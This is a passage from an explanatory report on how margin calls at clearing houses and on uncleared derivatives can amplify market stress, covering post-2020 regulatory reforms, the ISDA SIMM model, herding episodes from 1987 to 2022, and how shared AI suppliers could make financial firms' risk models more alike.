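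Damping can also postpone a call without removing it. Suppose volatility jumps to 2.5% and stays there, and margin may rise by only 10% a day. The clearing house then needs ten days of calls to get from 100 to 250, and is short of margin on the first nine. If a clearing member looks weak on the third day, the clearing house will be tempted to lift the limit and demand the remaining 117 at once. Most firms would not have planned for a call that large, and they would already have spent cash on the earlier ones.

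The prospect of relief in a crisis may also change how firms behave beforehand. According to a study described in the Risk.net article *Lower margin can fuel procyclicality in CCPs*, relaxing margin in stress to prevent a spiral could encourage firms to take more risk, which could do as much harm as the spiral. This objection applies more to caps and speed limits than to buffers and floors, which make risk-taking more expensive in good times.

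Gurrola-Perez (2020) argued in *Procyclicality of CCP margin models* that the focus on initial margin is misplaced, because variation margin accounts for most of what firms have to pay. This is true for the buyer in the worked example, who is on the losing side. With margin set at 2.326 times volatility, the 5% fall in price raises initial margin by about 0.7% of the contract's value, while the buyer owes 5% in variation margin. A fully used buffer cuts the buyer's total bill from 5.7% to 5.1%. But the 5% is a transfer from buyer to seller, so for the market as a whole the buffer removes about four fifths of the new demand for collateral.

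## What regulators changed after 2020 and 2022

After the margin calls of March 2020 and 2022, regulators chose to make margin calls easier to foresee and to press firms to keep enough cash ready to meet them. They did not choose to limit how fast clearing houses may raise initial margin. By late 2026 most of the new measures were still recommendations or drafts.

### Who makes the rules

Three international bodies wrote most of the new texts. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) sets standards for banks, the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) for payment systems and clearing houses, and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) for securities and derivatives markets. The Financial Stability Board coordinates their work. None of the four can make law, so their members, mostly central banks and regulators, agree on a text and then write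 it into their own rules, sometimes after their parliaments have changed the law.

In January 2025 the committees published three reports on margin and advised firms and regulators to read them together with a fourth, which the Financial Stability Board had issued in December 2024 (BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO, *Global standard-setting bodies publish three final reports on margin*, 2025). The table shows how much force each measure had by late 2026.

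| Measure | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals 1–8 on cleared initial margin | Clearing houses | Draft guidance and disclosure standards, with consultation until June 2026 |
| Proposals 9–10 on cleared initial margin | Clearing members | Recommended, but absent from those drafts |
| Eight practices on cleared variation margin | Clearing houses | Examples of how to meet existing standards |
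| Eight recommendations on uncleared margin | Dealers and their trading partners | Recommended |
| Recommendations on readiness for margin calls | Insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other non-banks | Recommended |
| EMIR 3 | EU clearing houses and clearing members | Binding law |
| Bank of England rulebook | UK clearing houses | Near-final, with older rules binding until it takes effect |
| SEC rule on intraday margin | US securities clearing houses | Binding |

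### The ten proposals on cleared initial margin

A margin simulator shows a firm how much initial margin it would owe on a given portfolio. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO found that 82% of 28 clearing houses already offered one. Of those simulators, 57% included add-ons, but only 14% could show what a firm would owe in a stressed market.

Under the first two proposals, every clearing house should offer a simulator to its members and, where feasible, to their clients. The simulator should cover at least five to 20 stress scenarios, including past crises such as March 2020 and the invasion of Ukraine, along with the main add-ons that apply to all members. Clearing houses had strongly opposed forward-looking tools, arguing that they are costly, that few firms use the existing ones and that firms would rely on them too much. As a compromise, the committees let them reuse their existing scenarios for sizing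 default funds.

A simulator of this kind estimates only part of the margin a firm must provide. For the power company in the 2022 example, it would have covered €14 million of the extra €34 million, but not the other €20 million, which was variation margin. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO saw value in exploring simulators that include both kinds of margin.

The committees also encouraged each clearing house to add its own scenarios, partly so that clearing houses would not all manage risk in the same way. If every firm prepares for the same few past crises, the next crisis may leave them all short of cash at once.

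Under proposals 3 to 5, clearing houses should explain to members why they chose their model, lookback period and confidence level, and tell the public which anti-procyclicality tools they use. Their quarterly public figures should split initial margin into the core model's part and add-ons, and report backtests for their most important contracts. In an earlier survey, only 46% of banks and brokers said they had the data and tools to estimate a clearing house's margin call in advance. But all the clearing houses that answered the later survey considered their disclosures sufficient, and 41% worried about disclosing too much. Some feared that firms would reverse-engineer the model and arrange their portfolios to look safer than they were.

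The committees had also wanted more frequent figures, but they dropped the idea after clearing houses warned that rushing would produce errors. The public data therefore still come out once a quarter, with a delay of one to two months. They are useful for studying a crisis afterwards but come out too late to help during one.

Proposals 7 and 8 concern how clearing houses govern their models. Each clearing house should have an internal framework that weighs responsiveness against coverage and cost. The framework could set a threshold that triggers a model review when margin rises too fast, though the threshold does not stop the increase. Proposal 8 also contains the rules on staff overrides described earlier. 42% of the clearing houses had overridden their models since 2020.

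The 2024 draft would have made the total size and duration of overrides public. Clearing houses objected during the consultation that this could discourage them from overriding the model even when prudence required it (BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO, 2025). Under the final version, only regulators see the numbers, and affected members receive a qualitative explanation.

The last two proposals concern clearing members. Proposal 9 responds to energy companies' complaints in 2022 about unexplained margin multipliers. It would have members tell each client how much its margin differs from the clearing house's and why, and give appropriate notice when they change how they calculate it. Members could still raise margin quickly in a crisis. Under proposal 10, members would tell each clearing house about their exposures and possible cash needs at other clearing houses. A clearing house that knows only its own margin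 calls cannot judge whether a member faces others on the same day. Members resisted, and the committees left out any mandatory list of what to report.

### A standard measure of responsiveness

Clearing houses measure how much their margin rises in stress, but they do so over different periods, so outsiders cannot compare the results. Proposal 6 would give clearing houses a common measure that compares the percentage change in margin with the percentage change in volatility.

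Let *m*(*t*) be the initial margin on one contract on day *t*. The "large call" is the biggest percentage rise in margin over any stretch of up to *n* business days:

large call = the maximum of [*m*(*s*) − *m*(*s* − *d*)] / *m*(*s* − *d*), for 1 ≤ *d* ≤ *n*,

where *s* covers every day in the observation period. At the end of each quarter, the clearing house would calculate this for *n* = 1 and *n* = 20, over both the past three months and the past year. That gives four figures for each of its most relevant contracts, of which it should choose at least five to 20.

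Volatility is the standard deviation of the contract's daily returns over the previous three months. The clearing house applies the same formula to volatility, but only within ten business days either side of the margin jump. The window matters because margin tends to lag volatility. In an S&P 500 example from the report, volatility made its largest jump on 5 March and margin on 17 March.

In the earlier worked example, a 5% fall in a market with volatility of 1% a day raises the three-month standard deviation by about 18%. A clearing house would publish that figure beside its one-day margin rise, which would be 56% if its model used a decay factor of 0.94 but only 11% if it used 0.99. A firm choosing where to trade could then see which clearing house would call for the most cash after the same shock.

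The comparison is less clear when the contract's price changes a lot, because the measure uses the amount of margin in money, not the margin rate. If the price triples while the rate and volatility stay the same, margin rises 200%, and the clearing house looks very responsive even though its model has not raised the rate. Much of the rise in European gas margins in 2022 came from higher prices in this way. The committees' remedy is for clearing houses to publish the contract's price where it is not already public.

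CCP Global (2026), an association whose 45 members run more than 60 clearing houses, reported that some members want the standard-setters to drop the measure as it stands. They object that a figure for a single contract misses the credit many clearing houses give for offsetting positions when they set margin for a whole portfolio.

The objection is reasonable, because a firm's total margin can rise by much more than the published increases for individual contracts. Suppose a firm holds two contracts whose prices usually offset each other. Each needs $100 of margin on its own, but the clearing house takes 80% off the total, so the firm posts $40. In a crisis, the margin on each contract rises by half, to $150, and the two prices offset each other less reliably, so the discount shrinks to 50%. The firm must now post $150, an increase of 275%, while the published increase for each contract is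 50%.

BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO based the standard measure on single contracts because their volatility is well defined and easier to match with a change in margin. A portfolio measure would also depend on which portfolio the clearing house picked. Simulators complement the standard measure, which lets outsiders compare clearing houses, by calculating the margin on a firm's actual portfolio.

CCP Global also warned that figures from a quiet market would lead firms to underestimate the cash they need. This is a real danger because the published figure covers only one year, so a crisis drops out of it about a year later. Older figures will remain in past disclosures, but that history will take years to build up.

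### Why there is no hard limit on margin increases

BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO decided early on to seek "informative baseline expectations and not universal hard thresholds". Clearing houses and their products differ too much for a single threshold to suit them all. A ceiling loose enough for share margins in March 2020 would have had no effect on interest-rate swaps. International standards also put adequate margin ahead of stable margin, so a limit that left a clearing house short of collateral would conflict with them. The committees considered it "reductive" to judge a model on responsiveness alone.

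Regulators' approach assumes that firms sell in a panic partly because margin calls surprise them. This has some support, since about a quarter of clients found their largest calls in March 2020 completely unpredictable. But a forecast of a large call helps only a firm that can afford to prepare for it. Margin simulators also show each firm only its own calls. Each firm's plan may look sound on its own even if several plan to meet their calls by withdrawing from the same money market funds, as Dutch pension funds and insurers did in 2020.

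Clearing houses, similar institutions and their associations submitted 15 of the 27 responses to the 2024 consultation. The committees noted that respondents tended to be more supportive of new duties for other sectors than for their own.

Most of the clients and clearing members who responded to the 2026 drafts wanted them to go further. ISDA, the derivatives trade body, called the drafts an important first step and said members and clients had been poorly placed to plan for the margin calls of 2020 and 2022. It also criticised the drafts' watered-down language on simulators and transparency, according to Regulation Asia's *Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures*. FIA (2026), which represents the futures industry, asked for simulators that clients can use and that cover every material part of the margin requirement.

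CCP Global replied that a clearing house often does not know who the clients are. It objected that the drafts covered only the eight proposals for clearing houses and left out the two for clearing members, which it considered even more urgent because no existing standard covers what members tell their clients about margin. Clearing houses have an interest in sharing the burden with their members, but the experience of 2022 supports the objection. If a broker charges its client twice the clearing house's margin, even a perfect simulator of the clearing house's model shows the client only half of what it must post.

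### Variation margin, uncleared trades and firms' own cash

The second report of January 2025 covers variation margin at clearing houses. It gives eight examples of effective practice for collecting and passing on these payments efficiently and for helping firms prepare for unusually large calls. The slow payout of intraday margin makes this somewhat urgent, but the examples only illustrate how to meet existing standards, and clearing houses do not have to adopt them.

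For trades outside clearing houses, regulators had the opposite worry about initial margin, that the industry's shared model had reacted too little in March 2020. They therefore wanted this margin to react more, while asking clearing houses to account for how much theirs reacts. BCBS-IOSCO's *Streamlining variation margin processes and initial margin responsiveness of margin models* (2025) makes eight recommendations, four aimed at keeping variation margin flowing in stressed markets and four at keeping initial margin in line with market conditions. It says supervisors should then check whether the model has become responsive enough to extreme shocks.

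The Financial Stability Board's report of December 2024 was aimed at the firms that have to find the cash, particularly insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other non-banks. Its eight recommendations cover three areas:

- **Governance.** Firms should treat margin calls as part of their liquidity risk and have a plan for raising cash in an emergency.
- **Stress tests.** They should test whether they could meet calls in extreme but plausible markets, using past and invented scenarios.
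- **Collateral.** They should hold enough cash and varied liquid assets, and make sure that they can deliver them on time.

These recommendations target the point in the feedback loop where a firm short of cash starts to sell. The slow transfers from British pension schemes in September 2022 show why the third area matters. The recommendations are difficult to enforce because non-banks answer to many different supervisors, and some non-banks have never faced liquidity requirements like those for banks.

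### What became law in the EU, the UK and the US

On 6 May 2026, CPMI-IOSCO (2026) published drafts for comment that would put proposals 1 to 8 into practice. The drafts would add proposals 1–4 and 7–8 to CPMI-IOSCO's 2017 guidance on clearing houses' resilience, and proposals 5 and 6 to the public disclosure standards. The guidance describes acceptable ways of meeting the 2012 Principles and doesn't add new standards. CPMI-IOSCO would encourage clearing houses to make the disclosure changes within 12 months of the final text.

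The European Union had already revised its main derivatives law, the European Market Infrastructure Regulation. The revision, EMIR 3, has been in force since December 2024. It requires clearing members to explain to clients how clearing houses' margin models work and to simulate the margin clients might owe in different scenarios. These binding requirements cover much of what the international drafts leave out. EMIR 3 also permanently allows bank and public guarantees as collateral, subject to conditions, a measure that began as emergency relief for energy companies. It does not cap margin increases.

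ESMA drafts the detailed technical standards. CCP Global noted that the final standards dropped a requirement for clearing houses to disclose their sources of prices and market data, and asked CPMI-IOSCO to make a similar change.

The UK kept the EU's clearing rules when it left the bloc, and the Bank of England is now moving them into its own rulebook. The Bank's *Ensuring the resilience of CCPs* (2025) proposed leaving most of them unchanged and listed margin transparency among seven areas for material reform. The Bank expected final rules from mid-2026 at the earliest. Clearing houses would then have six months to adapt, or 12 months for their margin simulators. The exchanges' association WFE (2025) supported phasing in the changes.

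The Bank of England published near-final rules for clearing houses on 16 November 2026, according to *Bank of England eases CCP capital and margin plans* (Wraight, 2026). Clearing houses will have to give clients a simulator on request where feasible, and indicate how margin calls could develop in stress scenarios. Simulators need to include only material add-ons, and public descriptions of what makes a model responsive can stay at a high level. The Bank kept its procyclicality policy unchanged, except to confirm that clearing houses may apply the anti-procyclicality buffer to individual risk factors for products such as options. It intends to finalise the rules once the new legal framework takes effect in the first quarter of 2027, which depends on the Treasury revoking the old law.

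In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees clearing houses for futures and most swaps, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees those for securities and share options. Neither requires clearing houses to choose from a set of tools like the EU's buffer, stress weight and floor. The main recent change came in October 2024, when the SEC adopted a rule requiring securities clearing houses to monitor their exposures during the day and to be able to call margin as often as circumstances warrant, including when markets are unusually volatile. The rule protects clearing houses better, but it may also bring cash demands forward on the worst days, an effect that the international proposals try to soften.

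### Margin in the shocks of 2025 and 2026

Markets have since had two large shocks. In April 2025 the US government announced sweeping tariffs. The governor of the Bank of England wrote to the British finance minister that variation margin requirements at clearing houses rose by 149%, and that members met them. This is reassuring about members' cash, but the figure does not show how initial margin models behaved and does not cover the members' clients.

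The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, set off a new energy shock. *Record Q1 2026 CCP IM disclosures* (Clarus, 2026) shows that cleared initial margin on 31 March was at a record for interest-rate swaps, credit derivatives and exchange-traded derivatives. *OCC initial margin hits record $223bn after 38.1% surge* (Walker, 2026) reports that initial margin at the clearing house OCC rose 38.1% to a record $223 billion in the second quarter, and that its clients' net requirements nearly doubled. OCC's increase of more than $60 billion was about a fifth of the rise at all clearing houses in March 2020.

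These totals are hard to interpret because they mix the effects of larger positions, higher prices and stricter models. OCC's members mainly clear options on shares, so the energy shock may have contributed little to its record.

Energy clearing should give a better test. Walker (2026) reported in *CCIL leads CCPs with record margin calls* that European Commodity Clearing, which clears trades for the German exchange EEX, had called the most margin in five years. If so, the calls were larger than in 2022, but they came ahead of a first auction of emissions allowances, so new business may explain some of them.

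Better data would still not show whether the reforms worked, because hardly any were in place. The tariff shock came three months after the January 2025 reports, and the war began before CPMI-IOSCO had published its drafts. The EU's new law was in force in both episodes, but its detailed standards came later than the law. At most, the 2025 and 2026 episodes tested changes that clearing houses and firms had made on their own initiative since 2020.

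Clearing houses had also been changing their models. *Clearing banks pick holes in VAR-based CCP margin models* (Clancy, 2026) reported in June that newer models based on value-at-risk reduce "cliff effects", which are sudden jumps in margin from one level to another. Banks complained that the new models were harder to predict and prone to setting margin too low. If the banks are right, the new models have made it harder for firms to plan ahead, even though the transparency rules are supposed to help them do so.

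Regulators could isolate the models' contribution by repeating the static-portfolio calculation they used for March 2020. The standard measure would also help because it tracks the margin on a single contract, which firms' trading does not affect. If proposal 6 had been in force, the disclosures for the first half of 2026 would have included this measure for every major energy contract.

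## What happened when firms shared models or strategies before AI

Firms that use the same risk model might react to a shock in the same way and at the same time. March 2020 provided a test of this, because most large banks shared one margin model for uncleared derivatives while each clearing house used its own. Episodes in 1987, 1998, 2007 and 2022 show what happened when many investors followed similar strategies or faced similar limits.

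### The model that most large banks share

International rules on initial margin for uncleared trades took effect in September 2016, and the two sides of a trade then had to agree on an amount. Banks using their own models would often have disagreed. Firms could have used a standard schedule set by regulators, but many expected it to require too much margin, according to O'Malia (2026) in *10 Years of the ISDA SIMM*, so they worked through ISDA to build the Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM). More than 400 groups of firms now use it.

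The calculation starts from sensitivities, the amounts that a portfolio gains or loses when a market price moves by a small, fixed step. The firm multiplies each sensitivity by a risk weight that ISDA publishes. Take an oil contract that gains or loses $1 million when the oil price moves by 1%. Until December 2021 the risk weight for crude oil was 20, so the contract needed $20 million of margin. If a firm has two positions that need *a* and *b* on their own, and ISDA's published correlation between them is *ρ*, the two together need

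√(*a*² + *b*² + 2*ρab*).

For positions above a size threshold, the firm also multiplies the margin required per dollar of exposure by the square root of the ratio of the position's size to the threshold. A position four times the threshold therefore needs twice as much margin per dollar.

Yesterday's price swings have little effect on this calculation. ISDA's (2026) methodology, for use from July 2026, includes current market volatility for options on interest rates and credit, but its risk weights stay fixed until the next version.

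As a result, margin requirements on uncleared trades changed very little in March 2020. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO reported that collateral posted under the uncleared margin rules averaged $47.5 billion a day in February, $50.7 billion in March and $43.2 billion in April. The March increase was 7%, compared with about 40% at clearing houses. The uncleared figures come from Acadia, which processes margin calls, and reflect the trades firms held at the time, so changes in positions may have hidden some movement. Other collateral on uncleared trades rose much more. Variation margin balances, for example, rose from $248 billion to $384 billion.

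The drawback of that calm was the jump in exceedances described earlier, to over 5% in March. The rate fell back below 2% in April. The shortfalls that qualified for review came from shares and from indices of commercial mortgage debt, and by the end of September none of those portfolios still needed extra margin. Sharing a model had not synchronised the banks' margin calls, but it had synchronised their errors, because every user had the same risk weights and any that were too low were too low for everyone.

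### How SIMM has sped up

In 2020 ISDA recalibrated SIMM once a year, using the three most recent years of data and one year of stress from the 2008 crisis. The data from March 2020 first affected margin in December 2021, 21 months after the shock (Clarus, *ISDA SIMM v2.4*, 2021). Clarus, which sells margin software, calculated that the new version raised margin on a sample of portfolios by about 12%, and by 30% with one trading partner. The risk weight for crude oil rose from 20 to 29, so the contract above would have needed $29 million. *Margin costs leap on Simm rejig and rates hikes* reports an Acadia analysis in which an annual update with new stress data raised requirements by as much as a third.

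After interest rates became volatile in late 2022, ISDA recalculated the main interest-rate weights without waiting for the annual update, and the new weights took effect in July 2023. Firms disliked the unexpected change. O'Malia (2023), in *ISDA SIMM to Move to Semiannual Calibration*, conceded that such updates were "complex and unpredictable", and *Why Isda ditched ‘off-cycle’ updates for Simm* adds that regulators also wanted a predictable schedule. Since 2025, ISDA has recalibrated twice a year regardless of market conditions.

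The version that ISDA (2026) released for 11 July 2026 uses data up to the end of 2025, so it leaves out the volatility that followed the outbreak of war with Iran in February 2026. The next version, calibrated on data to the end of June, is the first to include it. A shock now takes between five months and a year to reach the risk weights, compared with up to almost two years under the old cycle. EU firms must apply to their regulators before they adopt each revision, and ISDA (2024) warned that this could lengthen each cycle by one to four months.

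ISDA did not expect the faster cycle to make margin materially more procyclical, because at least a quarter of the calibration data comes from a period of stress and the change mostly brings forward increases that would happen anyway. This is plausible, since six new months are only an eighth of a four-year sample and users see the new weights about two months before they apply. But the new weights take effect for every user on the same day. If regulators pushed SIMM to react within days, more than 400 groups of firms would face higher requirements at once.

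### Different models that rose together

The clearing houses' models had much less in common. Besides the different settings described earlier, some estimated value-at-risk while others used expected shortfall. Confidence levels differed even in markets with only a few clearing houses.

Their margin jumped anyway, and at a similar average speed in every type of market. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO attributed about 90% of the total increase to the core models, which react to price moves, and 10% to add-ons. Differences between the models affected the size of the increases but had little effect on their direction. Models using two and ten years of data give different estimates of a market's risk, but a record fall in prices raises both.

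Clearing houses' margin models also proved wrong at the same time, even though they differed. In April 2025, after the US tariff announcement, the VIX index of expected share-price volatility rose 94% in six days. J.P. Morgan's head of derivatives clearing described margin breaches "as high as 200%", particularly on share-index futures, in FIA's *How clearing members managed market volatility*. Required margin at the major clearing houses rose by $51.4 billion that month, the largest increase since March 2022, according to *Tariff rout lifts required IM by $51bn*.

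SIMM and the clearing houses cover different trades, so the comparison between them is imperfect, but BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO considered it useful because volatility in the main underlying markets was similar. ISDA and IIF, which represent derivatives users and large financial institutions, also attributed the different reactions to differences between the models. On this evidence, how fast the models reacted mattered more than whether firms shared one.

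### What has to be alike for firms to sell together

Two firms can be similar in three ways that affect the price differently, though people often treat them as one. They can have similar models, which turn the same price move into similar estimates of risk. They can have similar positions, so that the same price move hurts both. They can also have similar constraints, such as a margin call or a value-at-risk limit that neither can meet without selling.

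The invented example from earlier helps to separate them. A 5% fall hits a market where volatility is 1% a day, and selling one contract out of 100 lowers the price by 0.1%. Now divide the 100 contracts equally between two firms, A and B:

| Situation | Net contracts sold | Further fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Both bought contracts, both models use *d* = 0.97, neither has spare cash | 24 | 2.4% |
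| As above, but A uses *d* = 0.94 and B uses *d* = 0.99 | 23 | 2.3% |
| Both use 0.97, but B has a reserve worth 31% of its margin | 12 | 1.2% |
| Both use 0.97, and B has a reserve worth 62% of its margin and buys what A sells | 0 | none |
| Both use 0.97, neither has spare cash, but B had sold 50 contracts short | 0 | none |

Giving the firms different models barely reduces their selling. Firm A, with the faster model, sells 36% of its position and firm B sells 10%, an average of 23%, compared with 24% when both use 0.97. Firm A's faster model also raises firm B's margin. If both firms used 0.99, they would sell 10% each and margin would immediately stop rising. But firm A's sales help push the price down by 2.3%, which is more than firm B's volatility estimate of 1.1%, so firm B's margin rises a second time. The average speed of the models matters much more than the spread between them.

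Spare cash helps far more. With a reserve of 31%, firm B can meet its margin call without selling, and the further fall in price is too small to raise margin again. With 62%, it can also post margin on the contracts that firm A has to sell, and the price does not move.

In the last case the firms have the same model and the same shortage of cash, but the price holds. Firm B's margin also rises by 31%, so it has to buy back 12 contracts just as firm A has to sell 12. Every futures contract has a buyer and a seller, so margin calls push the price down only when the firms that cannot pay are mostly buyers, and up when they are mostly sellers, as with the European energy producers in 2022.

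### Portfolio insurance in 1987

In the 1980s, advisers offered pension funds and other investors portfolio insurance, a formula for selling share-index futures when the market fell and buying them back when it rose. It was a substitute for limiting losses with a put option, which is the right to sell at a fixed price. According to stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, by a staff member of the official inquiry, the losses from selling low and buying high were supposed to be less than the price of an option. In his account, the problem was that the firm behind the idea and its imitators sold it to too many investors.

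The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by Nicholas Brady, estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion of shares by October 1987, after growing more than fourfold that year. A typical formula called for selling over 20% of a portfolio after the market fell 10%.

The market fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October, after a bad trade figure and a tax proposal that hurt the shares of takeover targets. By Friday evening the insurers' formulas required at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told its client to sell 70% of the client's remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that more sales were coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

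On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of futures volume excluding floor traders' own dealing, and three of them sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. Together, these sales were about 15% of the $41 billion traded in the two markets, but only a small fraction of what the insurers' formulas required. The presidential task force that investigated the crash blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Each investor had chosen a strategy that worked only if few others needed to sell at the same time.

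In the task force's sample of large institutions, the insurers' net sales on the New York Stock Exchange that day were about six times those of mutual funds. The mutual funds sold more shares, $2.2 billion against $1.7 billion, but they also bought $1.9 billion, while the insurers bought only $0.4 billion.

The US futures regulator disagreed that this selling had caused the crash. CFTC (1988) examined the "cascade theory", in which portfolio insurance pushes down futures prices and arbitrage traders then spread the fall to the share market. It concluded that the theory described at most a brief and limited realignment of futures and share prices, caused by a change in what investors thought shares were worth. Foreign markets fell too, which also points to a wider cause, though the task force thought their fall was predictable given New York's dominance. Grundfest (1988), a commissioner at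 the US securities regulator, called the analyses "conflicting".

The Dow regained 102 of its 508 lost points on Tuesday, and took almost two years to return to its earlier peak. If forced selling had caused the whole fall, prices should have recovered much sooner. The insurers' sales probably explain much of the crash's speed but less of its size.

### Value-at-risk rules and the crisis of 1998

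In the 1990s the worry shifted from portfolio insurance, which investors chose to buy, to value-at-risk models, which regulators encouraged. From 1998, international rules let large banks use their own models to work out how much capital they needed against trading losses.

In his 2000 essay *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge*, the economist Avinash Persaud warned that banks measuring risk from the same recent prices would crowd into assets that had looked safe, then all try to sell when those assets stopped looking safe. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), by Jon Danielsson, Hyun Song Shin and several colleagues, similarly argued that common value-at-risk rules could make a crisis worse by leading banks to sell at the same time.

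In 1998, shared trading strategies seemed to amplify a market shock. Russia defaulted on its domestic debt that August, and investors moved into the safest bonds. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that used borrowed money to bet that the prices of similar assets would converge, lost 44% of its capital that month. Many banks' trading desks had made the same bets. As prices moved apart, the desks lost money and their risk estimates rose. Desks that cut their positions to stay within their risk limits pushed prices further apart. In September, fourteen banks and brokers put $3.6 billion into the fund to prevent its collapse.

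One good reply from critics of the herding argument was that the capital rule responded slowly to changes in measured risk. It set the requirement at the higher of the previous day's value-at-risk and at least three times its average over the last 60 trading days. If value-at-risk doubled overnight and stayed there, the average would rise by only 1.7% on the first day and take 60 trading days to double. The rule alone could not have forced a sudden sale, but a bank's internal limits, which often apply to the daily figure, could have.

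The other reply is that banks held different positions. Philippe Jorion's *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* found a fair amount of diversification across the trading revenues of large US banks, which he took as evidence against herding. But his revenue data were quarterly, so a few days of joint selling could easily go undetected.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered a different explanation for the 1998 crisis. He concluded from interviews with people involved that other traders had imitated Long-Term Capital Management's successful trades, creating a large set of overlapping positions that unwound at once. On his account, these shared positions caused most of the damage. Value-at-risk limits may still have determined which firms sold first. In March 2020, for which better data are available, large hedge funds with less room under their own limits sold more Treasuries.

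### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In August 2007 a group of hedge funds with secret, competing models lost money at the same time. The funds used computers to rank thousands of shares, then bought the ones that looked cheap and sold short the ones that looked expensive, aiming to make money whichever way the market moved.

In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo had no records of the quantitative funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy that buys the shares that have just done worst and sells those that have just done best. Without borrowing, it lost 1.2% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.8% on Wednesday and 2.9% on Thursday, then gained 5.9% on Friday. The funds used borrowed money, which multiplied such losses. The US market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so general bad news about shares cannot explain the losses.

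Khandani and Lo propose that one large fund or bank desk had to sell its share portfolio quickly, perhaps to meet a margin call on an unrelated position. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that other funds also owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares that those funds had sold short. The other funds then hit their own loss limits and cut positions too. The rebound on Friday supports this explanation.

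They called this a hypothesis, and nobody has publicly established who sold first. In a follow-up study of individual transactions, they found signs that funds had been cutting positions since July and that traders who normally stand ready to buy began pulling back on 8 August. The funds' selling and the traders' withdrawal may both have contributed.

Unlike banks that share SIMM, the funds had built separate models, but they used much the same data and research and ended up with overlapping positions. Each fund kept its portfolio secret, so nobody could see the overlap until prices moved. The same could happen to firms that buy their AI models from different suppliers.

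### British and Dutch pension funds in 2022

The British funds that sold gilts in September 2022 held similar positions because they were hedging the same risk for pension schemes. Pension schemes owe payments decades ahead, and the value of those payments moves with long-term interest rates much as the price of a long-dated gilt does. Hedging this risk is prudent for each scheme. But pension schemes were also the main natural buyers of long-dated gilts, so few other investors were ready to buy when the funds had to raise cash. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of gilts to stop the spiral of forced sales.

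The dispute is over how much of the fall came from the government's budget and how much from the funds' sales, though the study described earlier attributes at least half to the sales. Either way, a risk model played little part, because losses on borrowed money were enough to push up the funds' leverage.

Dutch pension funds are the closest comparison. They had similar positions and also faced large collateral calls in 2022. They had quicker access to their own cash, however, and met the calls without a comparable spiral. Euro area rates rose less abruptly than British rates that September, so access to cash may not be the whole explanation.

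In March 2023 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended that the British funds hold enough collateral to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. This makes forced sales much less likely in an ordinary shock, but it also gives many funds a similar threshold. A larger or faster rise could force the funds that hold only the minimum to sell at the same time.

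## How AI could make firms' risk models more alike

In August 2007, quantitative funds that had built their models in secret still ended up selling the same shares. AI could make such overlap more common, because banks, insurers and fund managers now get models, data and computing from many of the same suppliers. It could also make firms' models less alike if they use it to get more out of information that only they have.

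### What financial firms use AI for

The most detailed figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. It found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% two years earlier, most commonly to improve internal processes, strengthen cybersecurity and catch fraud. Firms rated 16% of their uses as highly important, and 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a few companies train and many others adapt, accounted for 17% of uses.

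Firms have since moved AI closer to the decisions that drive the feedback loop. Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) describes British firms extending AI to core activities such as market monitoring and risk management. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), which covers a European Central Bank study, reports that euro area banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management.

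*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the ESRB's scientific committee, cites a spring 2023 survey of 85 EU banks. Most of the banks neither used AI nor planned to use it soon. Those that used it relied mainly on decision trees and regression, which a bank can train on its own loan records. Few used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, though Cecchetti and colleagues warn that the field changes so fast that figures from 2023 no longer describe it.

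Investment firms, including EU asset managers, mostly use AI to help people make decisions. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the hedge fund Bridgewater has AI suggest research questions. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders said they expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue AI agents.

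Even AI that only advises people can affect the loop:

| Use of AI | Decision it can change | Possible effect in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Credit lines, and the margin multipliers that brokers charge clients | Firms lose credit just when they need cash |
| Risk monitoring | Limits on positions | Trading desks sell |
| Forecasts of collateral needs | How much cash to hold back | Firms hoard cash or withdraw it from funds |
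| Research and portfolio choice | Which assets to own | Firms hold the same positions before the shock |

AI is harder to use in setting initial margin. ISDA publishes every weight in SIMM, the shared model for uncleared trades, so its users should get the same result with or without AI. Clearing houses are under pressure to make their margin easier to predict, which discourages them from using models that are hard to explain.

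### How concentrated the suppliers are

In the 2024 British survey, outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses. The top three suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers (CMS, *BoE/FCA*). In the 2026 survey, third-party AI was present in 53% of the systems that matter most to firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The two surveys' shares of third-party AI are not directly comparable, because the 2024 figure covers all uses and the 2026 figure covers only the most important systems.

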